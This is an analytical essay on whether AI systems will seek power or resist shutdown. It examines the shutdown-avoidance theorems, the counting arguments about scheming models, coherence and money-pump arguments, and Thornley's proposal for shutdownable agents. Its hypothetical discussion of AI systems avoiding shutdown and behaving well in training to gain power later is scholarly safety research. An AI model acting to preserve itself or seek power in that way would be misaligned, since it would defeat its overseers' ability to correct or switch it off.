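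The discount rate raises a similar problem. In training, a language model typically gets a score for an answer or a completed task, and then the episode ends. That training fits both a goal that concerns only the current answer and a goal that concerns what happens for years afterwards. The theorem covers the second kind. It assumes one high discount rate for every goal it counts, so it can't show how likely training is to produce a model with long-term goals.

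Whether training states are out of reach depends again on whether we treat the text or the server as the state. If the text is the state, the model can never return to a state it saw in training, because the text only gets longer. But then it can't return to any state, so V is never greater than 1, n is zero, and the theorem makes no prediction.

On the server, the model can leave things as they are indefinitely, so there are recurrent states to which the theorem applies. The exact arrangement of files on a company's server will probably be new to the model, so the server's states count as unvisited. But networks generalise from what is familiar, so a model that learned to value a passing test on its training servers will probably value one on the company's server in much the same way. A reward function that reshuffles the values of all the new states may fit the training data perfectly,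 yet the network may be very unlikely to learn it.

Shutdown may not be new to the model either. The theorem requires a shutdown state that the agent never visited in training, but language models routinely stop at the end of an answer, and developers can also train them to stop when an operator interrupts. The model might still treat permanent shutdown differently from this kind of stopping, but if it treats them alike, the proof can no longer freely swap the reward for shutdown.

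The swap also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't mention. They assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to its training states, but it must also have been unable to reach the new situation from its training states. Suppose that in training the agent could either finish a task for a reward of 1 or wander off into unexplored territory, and that it always finished the task. If we now give an unexplored place a reward of 0.9 that the agent could collect ten times, wandering off would have been worth more, even with some discounting for delay. A capable agent with that goal would have wandered off, so the goal isn't compatible with what the agent did in training.

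Developers can use a model's behavior in training as evidence about its goals. If the model knew it had a chance to keep itself running and didn't take it, that is evidence against goals for which taking it would have been best, but not against goals for which waiting was better, for instance because the model expected an easier chance later.

### Counting what training could have found

Krakovna and Kramar turn a count of goals into a probability by assuming that training draws a goal at random. This assumption gives equal weight to every goal that fits the training data. Thorstad rejects the same equal weighting for reshuffled goals.

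Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning in 2024. Their main target was the argument that training would probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training to gain power later, because so many different goals would lead to that behaviour. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything useful. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs, and we show it ten new pictures. There are 1,024 ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect record in training. If training selected among these at random, the network would get about half of the new pictures wrong. Actual networks do far better, so training doesn't select evenly among all the functions that fit the training data.

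The example with nine places and a shutdown state also has 1,024 possibilities, and the same objection applies to it. Most of the 1,022 goals that avoid shutdown give unrelated values to unfamiliar states, much as most ways of labelling the pictures follow no pattern. If networks rarely learn random labels for pictures, we shouldn't assume that they learn random values for states.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had used a counting argument himself, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that training could find, not the functions these compute. His reason was that some functions have many more implementations than others.

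For example, suppose a program consists of 30 binary digits, and a rule that recognises cats by their shape needs ten of them. The other 20 can be anything, so about a million programs follow this rule. A program that labels the ten new pictures arbitrarily needs the same rule plus, say, 15 more digits to store and apply the exceptions. That leaves five spare digits, or 32 programs, for each of the 1,023 arbitrary labellings. The simple rule then accounts for 97% of the programs that fit the training data. Counting programs this way correctly predicts that networks generalise, so their success doesn't refute every counting argument.

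But anyone who accepts Hubinger's reply must also give up the theorem's easy count of goals. The majority for staying on was so large because of goals that assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar states, and those goals make up very little of the space of programs. Simple goals remain, and only some of them favour staying on. "Keep this number as high as possible for as long as possible" and "finish what the user asked for and stop" are both short, but only the first favours staying on. Which is easier for a network to learn depends on what it has already learned from text and on which tasks its developers reward.

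Ngo similarly describes the disagreement as being about how much training pressure it takes before a network learns goals that are only abstractly related to its data, such as reward, rather than the more concrete things it was working on. Both he and Cotra expect some pressure towards reward-like goals. Cotra treats a system that simply wants reward as the best case among systems that plan strategically, and concludes that even this case ends badly. Ngo strongly disagrees that it is the best case, because he finds it quite plausible that a network could just learn human values.

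## The coherence argument and the completeness axiom

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives an agent a goal, and Tarsney assumes agents that maximise expected utility. Defenders of the coherence argument try to justify these assumptions. In outline:

1. An agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to end up worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been.
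2. A sufficiently advanced AI system will not leave itself open to such losses.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, expects self-improving systems to reach a common design, which he traces to John von Neumann's work on economics. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that both economics and evolution push agents towards rational behaviour, because competitors look for each other's irrational habits and profit from them. But rivals can punish only the weaknesses they are already exploiting. A self-improving system can search its own design for every exploitable weakness, and it has a reason to remove each one unless the drawbacks would be too great. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies the step from having goals to having a utility function as a key assumption of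 Omohundro's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) applies the coherence argument to how machines will appear to people. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if people can't see a powerful machine defeating its own purposes, he thinks it may make sense for them to treat it as if it had consistent preferences.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

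Omohundro's version leans on a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, though Yudkowsky's does not. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give a probability to each outcome, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
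- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets the same lottery Z the rest of the time.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. We can work out the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose it prefers coffee to tea and tea to an empty cup, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a one-in-three chance of coffee, with an empty cup otherwise. Then utilities of 0 for the empty cup, 1 for tea and 3 for coffee represent its preferences.

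The theorem only relates two descriptions of an agent's preferences. It implies that if an agent violates an axiom, no utility function represents its preferences, but it doesn't imply that anyone can take the agent's money. The first premise of the coherence argument needs that further claim, which its defenders usually support with money pumps.

### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and will pay a cent each time to swap their slice for one they like better. A seller can swap the mushrooms for pineapple, the pineapple for onions, and the onions for mushrooms. The person now has the original slice and three cents less, and the seller can repeat the cycle. In Yudkowsky's version only the first swap costs a cent, but the person still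 loses money each cycle.

The seller relies on a customer who considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose instead that the customer knows all three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the series. They can tell that if they accept the onion slice, they will then swap it for mushrooms, which they like less than pineapple. So they refuse the onions, having paid only one cent for a slice they prefer. Philosophers who defend the axioms this way want money pumps that work even on agents who know all the offers in advance, and the simple pizza trade doesn't meet that standard.

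Yudkowsky builds another money pump from the Allais paradox, an experiment on choices between gambles. In his version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility u, the first preference requires 0.9u < 1 and the second requires 0.45u > 0.5, or 0.9u > 1. No utility function allows both. The preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is the same as tossing a coin for the chance to play the first pair.

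To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch set to the certain million. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails they play whichever gamble the switch selects. Before the toss, the player is choosing between the 50% and 45% gambles, so they pay a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they are now comparing a 90% chance with a certainty, so they pay another cent to move it back and end up two cents worse off than if they had left the switch alone.

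In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that nothing in them would count as a proof. He believes the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

### What the cited theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the results that writers on AI risk had cited for the first premise. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent them as expected-utility maximisers. The cited results either have nothing to do with dominated strategies, constrain only an agent's beliefs, or assume part of what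 the argument is meant to establish.

| Result | What it starts from | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Known probabilities and the four axioms | A utility function |
| Savage | A different list of axioms about preferences, including completeness | Both a utility function and the agent's probabilities |
| Cox | Rules for degrees of belief | Beliefs that behave like probabilities |
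| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its beliefs | Sure losses for beliefs that break the laws of probability |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over how things turn out in each circumstance | Undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility for some probabilities |

Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone assigns a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. They will trade one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They then lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. But this argument constrains only their beliefs. Someone with coherent probabilities may still be unable to rank an apple against an orange.

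The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose you can take an umbrella, a jacket or a sunhat without knowing whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 6 to you in rain and 4 in sun, the jacket 5 and 3, and the sunhat 1 and 9. The umbrella beats the jacket whatever the weather, so no probability of rain makes the jacket the best choice. The umbrella is best if you think rain is more likely than not, and the sunhat if you think it less likely. So if you avoid the jacket, you choose as if you had assigned some probability to rain. But the theorem takes the utilities as given. If you can't rank one of these outcomes against another, you can't assign them such numbers, and the theorem doesn't apply.

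Savage's axioms allow even dominated choices when there are infinitely many circumstances. They let an agent spread its belief evenly over all the positive whole numbers, so that each number has probability 0. Compare a bet that gives 1/n units of utility if the number n comes up with a bet that gives nothing. The first gives more whatever happens. But for any positive amount, however small, it gives more than that amount on only finitely many numbers, which together have probability 0. Its expected utility is therefore 0, and an expected utility maximiser may choose the bet that gives nothing. The title of a LessWrong post from April 2026, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, states the general claim.

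### The egg and the album

Because the theorems assume completeness, Thornley asks whether a money pump could show that advanced agents will have complete preferences. An agent that has to choose between X and Y can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, it will prefer one of them once a dollar is added to it. If it can't decide between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, it may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

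Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg and a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. They then offer A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. It now has the egg and a dollar less than it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of pump in 1997.

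Unlike the pizza customer, this agent could have turned down either swap without going against its preferences, because it never preferred what it was getting to what it was giving up. If it tosses a coin whenever it has a gap, it ends up with the egg less a dollar a quarter of the time. It can avoid even that by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option after turning down one it strictly prefers. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the egg less a dollar.

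A rule like this would be a poor defence if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that it won't, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what it will be offered, and can work out what it would do later. The agent has a problem only if it reaches a choice where every option is worse than something it gave up. If it foresees this, it will not give that thing up.

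Thornley traces the whole idea to Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which doesn't account for this kind of agent. Thornley says Omohundro mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity and assumed that any transitive set of preferences ranks everything. The strict preferences of the agent with the egg and the album contain no cycle, but they don't put the three options in a single order.

To follow the rule, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, perhaps over a long life. It also needs foresight, which is seldom possible in the real world. Suppose it gives up the egg for the album, a fire unexpectedly destroys the album, and the insurer offers a choice between the egg less a dollar and the egg less two dollars. Both options are worse than the egg, so the rule forbids them, and the agent needs an exception. Thornley thinks that losses suffered through ignorance of the future needn't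 mean the agent's preferences are defective. That is fair, but it means his proof covers an agent with better information than any real one has.

Still, we expect more capable agents to have better memories and more foresight. This undermines the view that agents will outgrow incomplete preferences as they become more capable. A capable agent can avoid losing the dollar while its preferences remain incomplete, though a less capable one might well lose it.

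### Disputes over the word and the axiom

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. Some preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids a particular way of defeating itself has some consistent structure. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, likewise covers results that map well-behaved beliefs or choices onto a mathematical structure, as well as results about dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem clearly counts by that standard. One critic compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem makes assumptions.

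Thornley replied that his usage matched the many passages he had collected, and that the label doesn't matter. If "coherence theorem" is defined narrowly, no such theorems exist, and if it is defined broadly, they exist but don't support the first premise. The critics have a point about ordinary usage, but Thornley is right about the argument. Another commenter used the voting example against the critics. If somebody cited Arrow's theorem to prove that important elections must be badly defective, we would want to check whether its assumptions fit those elections.

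If an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every possible swap, it can avoid being money-pumped only if its preferences have no cycles. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to go from Z back to X, or a seller could profit by leading it round the loop. But this argument rules out only cycles, and it can't establish completeness because a price for every swap already assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options.

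Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book examines money-pump arguments for all four axioms, criticized the rule itself in the comments on Thornley's post. He defends decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose now depends only on what it can still reach. Suppose two people each own the album, but one gave up the egg for it and the other inherited it. If both are offered the egg less a dollar, they have identical options, but Thornley's rule requires the first to refuse and allows the second to accept. Gustafsson thinks the first has no reason to refuse, because the egg they could once have had is no longer available. He also argues that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since an agent could avoid them equally well by completing its preferences.

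Thornley answered that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced systems will do. To block that prediction, Thornley needs to show only that these systems might follow such a rule. Most people let the past influence their choices, and artificial agents could remember it better. So even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the prediction also needs a reason to think that training or self-improvement produces agents that are rational in his sense.

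Other commenters suspected that the rule gradually makes an agent complete. After giving up the egg for the album, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agreed, but said all the gaps would close only once the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also explained how an observer could detect a gap in an agent whose underlying preferences stay fixed. Suppose it picks the egg over the album, later swaps the egg for the album, and then refuses to swap back for the egg plus a dollar. An indifferent agent would have swapped back for the extra dollar. But having turned down the egg plus a dollar, the agent must from then on refuse the plain egg too, so the test closes part of the gap it reveals.

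A stronger defence of completeness appeals to missed gains, which Thornley's rule doesn't prevent. An agent with gaps can be modelled as a committee of two members who can each veto any change. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers arrives. On heads the offer is worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and on tails it is the other way round. If the members veto whatever hurts them, they get nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agreement goes against nobody's preferences, but a committee that makes it behaves like a single agent maximising the sum of the two members' utilities. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued along these lines in a 2023 post, *Why Not Subagents?* The argument gives an agent a reason to fill gaps when it can foresee the offers and commit in advance, but it doesn't show that every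 gap will close.

Some commenters also doubted that any real agent could have complete preferences, because comparing every pair of options takes too much computation. Filling gaps hastily can also do harm. An agent might quickly decide that it prefers the album to the egg, and on another day that it prefers the egg less a dollar to the album. Since it still prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, its preferences now form a cycle. A seller who could previously only hope to profit from the gaps can now profit by leading the agent round the cycle.

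### Whether avoiding losses is worth the trouble

The philosopher Adam Bales questions both premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). On the first, he notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and would still pay a penny however small the risk became. That looks odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny does reduce the risk.

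On the second premise, Bales accepts that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will do a lot to make advanced AI competent, and that this will probably make it less exploitable than it would otherwise be. He doubts that this would remove every weakness. Company boards, for example, face ruthless competition and often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting has other advantages.

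Being unexploitable in this narrow sense has limited benefits. An agent can be exploited this way only by someone who knows its preferences, wants to profit from them, and controls the goods in question. Fraudsters and bullies mostly use false information and threats, which also work on agents whose preferences satisfy every axiom. An agent might protect itself better by putting its effort into understanding financial markets, for example, than into tidying up its preferences.

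Bales also finds a drawback in self-improvement, the process Omohundro relied on. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor without the cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which makes things worse by the original system's preferences. The original system therefore has some reason to keep its cyclic preferences.

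Bales ends with the weaker claim that these pressures push advanced AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it often meets and where others could exploit it. He is less sure than Thornley that completeness fails. In a footnote, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Rohin Shah opened a separate dispute about how much such a model would predict, and Katja Grace took it up in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

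Thornley's later work partly answers a critic who had challenged him to describe a capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes deliberately giving AI systems preference gaps, so that they have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later. Suppose such an agent can finish two tasks and be switched off after an hour, or finish three and be switched off after two hours. It still prefers finishing two tasks in an hour to finishing one, so it has a reason to work. But the extra task doesn't close the gap between the shorter and the longer run, much as the extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album, so the agent has no preference that would lead it to give up resources to avoid being switched off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) develops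 the proposal further. But developers would have to train these gaps in, so the proposal is not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

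## What coherence predicts, and how capable an agent must be

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, and advanced AI systems choose as expected-utility maximisers do, we can't tell what they will choose without knowing something about their utility functions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the 2021 paper on optimal policies with Turner, showed in 2018 that whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function.

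### A robot that twitches

Suppose a robot's motors follow a random number generator. It twitches its left or right arm three times, and on one run it goes left, right, right. If we assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven, the robot has maximised utility. If it breaks down after the second twitch, we can assign the 1 to breaking down at that moment instead. So no run could show that the robot failed to maximise utility. Shah adds that it makes little sense to talk of exploiting such a robot, since it doesn't seem to have preferences.

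His own formula covers everything the agent would do, including in situations that never arise. The agent gets 1 at each step where it follows its policy and 0 at any other step. An earlier paper used the same construction, and one of its authors noticed that it can fail to make the policy optimal if the agent is able to switch itself off. Suppose the policy is to twitch twice and then switch off, which scores 3. An agent that stays on at the third step and then obeys for ten more steps scores 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. To make the original behaviour optimal again, the formula must give 0 at every step after the first disobedience. So an agent has a reason to stay on only if it gains something from later steps that it would lose by stopping.

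One reader put a similar case to Shah, arguing that a robot that wanted to keep twitching would need to guard against breakdowns and might want resources for that. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat, but said that motors hooked up to random numbers aren't trying to do anything. The two robots might behave identically until somebody tries to switch them off. We can describe either as maximising expected utility, so we can't use that description to predict which one will resist.

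### What else the argument needs

Shah calls a system like the second robot goal-directed, a term he leaves to intuition. He thinks worries about power-seeking concern goal-directed systems, and that no coherence theorem implies that a system is one. He imagines a deterministic universe that an AI system can predict perfectly. Such a system would surely be no safer than one that faces uncertainty. But most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern probabilities. In that universe they require little more than that the system's preferences contain no cycles, which is too weak a requirement to derive an AI takeover from.

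To get from a utility function to power-seeking, we need to know that the agent cares about future states of the world, and not just about its own movements. The agent also needs a long horizon, as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Extra resources have to help it too, and the random twitcher has no use for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build the usefulness of resources into their formal model, where an optimal agent uses up the resources of a region it has no interest in because they raise its utility elsewhere.

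Simplicity gives some reason to expect goal-directedness. Shah expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Practical systems must also follow patterns of some kind, since a policy that responded arbitrarily to every possible history would need a look-up table too large for the physical universe. But a program that prints the letter A forever follows a very simple pattern without pursuing any future outcome.

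A more useful example is Google Maps, which finds plans for people to carry out but pursues no goals itself. One critic replied that Google Maps works only within a map it was given. A generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that resources and survival are useful. If people followed the system's plans without understanding them, it would hardly matter that people carried them out. Shah thought this depended on how the system searched for plans, and that it could search for plans that lead to what the person wants.

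He never concluded that AI systems will be harmless. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed ones, and later came to think reinforcement learning makes this more likely. But that is a claim about what people will build, which a theorem about preferences can't establish. The paper he wrote with Turner is consistent with this view. In reply to the twitching example, Turner said that some reward functions do make twitching optimal, and that his theorems show only that most don't.

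### Coherence about a final outcome

Some defenders think Shah's construction misses the point by letting the utility function reward anything, including the agent's own movements. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell instead consider a deterministic MDP in which the agent's score depends only on its state at a fixed final time. In this setting, some policies aren't optimal for any goal except the trivial one of valuing every final state equally.

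For example, suppose a robot can move between any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. If it preferred to end in one particular room, it would go there from the other two, so it must be indifferent between all three. Shah's method would reward the robot for each step it stays put, but the theorem does not allow this. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the result depends on this restriction. If rewards at earlier steps can take any value, every policy is again optimal for some non-trivial reward.

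The proof collects inconsistencies in a policy's choices. Suppose two corridors each lead to rooms A and B, and the robot goes to A from the first corridor and to B from the second. If the robot is optimal, its first choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and its second implies the reverse, so they are worth the same. If it ends up in the kitchen after A and in the garage after B, the kitchen and the garage must also be worth the same. Another inconsistency may imply that the garage and the attic are worth the same. A policy fits no goal if and only if such inconsistencies together imply that all the final states are worth the same.

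That is a weak requirement. With ten final states, a robot can be inconsistent about nine of them and still count as coherent if it reliably goes to the tenth whenever it can. A robot that always heads for "off" also counts as coherent, because it is optimal for the goal of being off. The theorem distinguishes agents that steer towards an outcome from agents that don't. To say which outcomes agents steer towards, we still have to weight the possible goals somehow, as Turner and Tarsney do.

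Wentworth and Lorell also respond to the objection that real agents aren't optimal. Suppose a robot chooses directly between final states, and each state it chooses is worth at most 0.05 less than the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it chooses inconsistently between two states, that shows only that their values differ by at most 0.05. If nine such inconsistencies link ten states in a chain, the first and last can differ by as much as 0.45. So an agent that makes small mistakes can still have a definite goal, but its choices reveal less about that goal.

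Uncertainty is harder to deal with. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in may act to find out, or store information in its surroundings, and Wentworth and Lorell say that this completely destroys their proof. Nearly every AI system that acts in the open world has this uncertainty.

Like the theorems about optimal policies, the result depends on how we choose the states. If a chatbot's state is all the text so far, it never faces the same pair of options from two different states, so it can't contradict itself and every policy passes the test, as every behaviour did for Shah. If the state is instead the files on a company's server, different commands can lead to the same state, so a model could fail.

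Wentworth's companion post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, similarly finds constraints on an agent when only its long-term utility counts. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to belong to this restricted class. The commenter accused defenders of switching between the unobjectionable claim that we can represent any agent as a utility maximiser and the claim that it will work like one internally, or with respect to resources that matter to us. The commenter thought nobody had properly argued for the second claim.

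### A pressure towards goals

In a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace gives a reason to expect such agents. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with the coherence arguments, but argues that they may still make some of it less likely.

She first makes the case for Shah's side. An airline could claim to have money-pumped a passenger who pays to fly away and come back, but the passenger isn't worried, because they care about the whole trip and not only where they end up. Perhaps the twitching robot also cares about whole histories.

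An agent that already has some interest in outcomes can have a reason to become more coherent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version of the pizza money pump in which someone pays for taxis around three cities, each time because they prefer the next one, and ends up back at the start $150 poorer. A tourist who enjoys the rides has no reason to change, but someone who wants the money for something else has a reason to drop one of the three preferences, which makes them more consistently directed at an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accordingly limits the pressure to become more goal-directed to agents that are already at least slightly so.

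Pressure toward coherence doesn't imply a capability threshold. Suppose each round of training or self-correction removes 10% of the remaining inconsistencies that hurt an agent's performance. About 35% remain after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty, and no particular round makes the agent dangerous. There would be a threshold if the pressure became much stronger past some point.

Grace thought the force probably doesn't exist for an agent with no goals at all. She found it unclear whether it becomes substantial as soon as an agent has some goals, or stays weak until the agent is almost fully goal-directed. Shah said the argument made sense and basically agreed with this description of its strength. Their shared uncertainty covers nearly the whole range of possible thresholds. A mildly goal-directed chatbot is already under pressure to become more so if the force is strong from the start, but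 even very capable systems may never be under much of this pressure if the force stays weak until near the end.

### Coherent in whose eyes?

Capability matters to the argument because the agent, its developers or the training process must detect the losses and remove them. Yudkowsky claims in his Arbital entry that sufficiently strong and general optimisation will eliminate behaviours that are plainly worse than some alternative that takes little computation to find. He does not expect perfect coherence. For example, a system may give a higher probability to a theorem and a helpful lemma both being true than it first gave to the theorem alone, because thinking about the lemma may help it see why the theorem holds. Those answers are incoherent, since two statements together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

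Yudkowsky therefore settles on the claim that people will not be able to predict where a sufficiently optimised agent will be badly incoherent. He reasons that the agent can foresee any incoherence we can, and that one damaging enough for us to notice is worth the agent's effort to remove.

This makes the condition depend on the observer. A beginner can't name a chess grandmaster's weaknesses in advance, but a rival preparing for a match often can. Similarly, a language model might look coherent to a casual user and incoherent to a researcher who has tried thousands of prompts on it. As researchers get better tools, a model could stop meeting the condition without changing.

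*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but looks for a connection between coherence and goals that he missed. Shah understood the comment as linking goal-directedness to how well we can predict a system by assuming it pursues a goal. He objected that many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing a goal, yet they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world.

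The Arbital entry doesn't specify how much optimisation is sufficient, but it lists ways a powerful system could be an exception to the coherence prediction. Some incoherences may be harmless and so not worth removing. There may be an undiscovered alternative better than expected utility. And developers might create a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power, then prevent it from improving itself or building successors. In a companion entry, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that a system powerful enough to affect human survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

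The last exception bears on language models. Developers make them by running fairly simple algorithms on vast amounts of data, and the finished model doesn't usually rewrite itself. But training is a strong optimisation process, so it is hard to say whether language models are optimised enough for Yudkowsky's conclusion to apply. In his account, an AI system can be very capable without being optimised that strongly.

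An advantage of this condition is that we could test it without waiting for a system to seek power. We could ask people to predict a system's incoherences and then check whether they were right. The test would need refining, though, because a system could pass it by being erratic. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options, its preferences will form a cycle a quarter of the time, but nobody can predict the direction of the cycle.

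### What the theory predicted in 2021

In September 2021 Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about these ideas in a series of online conversations moderated by Nate Soares. In the first, they discussed whether AI systems could far exceed people at understanding the world without pursuing goals in it. Ngo took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence that they could, since it managed a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a great many memorised, shallow patterns interacting. He suspected that making such models bigger would not produce AGI on its own, because their training hadn't found sufficiently deep ways of solving problems.

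He did allow for capable systems below the danger level. A shallow system might prove a hard theorem by learning patterns from practice against itself and searching widely. He usually regards the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as narrow, but here he thought it made a structural difference. He thought a village-idiot-level AGI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, and he was more concerned about an Einstein-level one. This threshold, which he stated more than a year before ChatGPT, depends on what the system trained on as well as its ability. It is also hard to apply to a system that is far better than Einstein at some tasks and worse than a child at others.

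Ngo suggested another way for a system to stay below the threshold. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might be excellent at them, yet forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory. Ngo called this losing coherence, by which he meant losing track of a task, not having inconsistent preferences. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI system's memory was an obvious precaution, but he doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that a model called Transformer-XL had trained on passages of roughly 380 word fragments and then coped with about 4,000. After that tenfold increase, he wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

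In the second conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Ngo thought that a theory with such strong implications for systems nobody has built should tell us something new about things we can check. Yudkowsky predicted that if we train "a large blob of layers" until it starts solving lots of novel problems, it will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures. He said it will then, "by default, usually, roughly", multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

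Ngo pointed out that he had asked for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's successes look like common sense. His examples were that people want some things more than others, and that people look for a way round regulations that stop them making money. He said we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, so we must reason from facts we already know. Ngo answered that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits known facts, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this.

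Ngo's request was reasonable, and people could have met it. One commenter proposed testing the theory on bacteria, which need several resources such as energy and amino acids. Suppose a bacterium makes the same amino acid by two routes, and the first uses 2 units of energy while the second uses 5. If it made one more by the first route and one fewer by the second, it would save 3 units of energy and still make the same amount of the amino acid. A well-optimised bacterium should therefore trade energy for the amino acid at the same rate everywhere. The commenter hadn't seen any evidence on whether real bacteria do.

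Yudkowsky's prediction about the blob of layers is testable in a similar way, since we can check whether a model trades one thing for another at a steady rate and takes probabilities into account. Its condition is vague, because people can disagree about when a system has begun to solve "lots of novel problems". And even if the prediction came true of an assistant that only wants to finish the user's spreadsheet, we couldn't infer that the assistant wants power without knowing what it gives weight to.

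In a later conversation, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. But it didn't convince Yudkowsky that the same architecture would reach human-equivalent performance at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. In the first conversation, he had said that the dangerous system would probably be one that people could make more capable by turning up a dial, such as how deeply it searches. GPT-3 had no such dial, but developers have since added one by training language models to spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. By that description, today's models are closer to the danger level than GPT-3 was.

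### Later attempts to say where the line is

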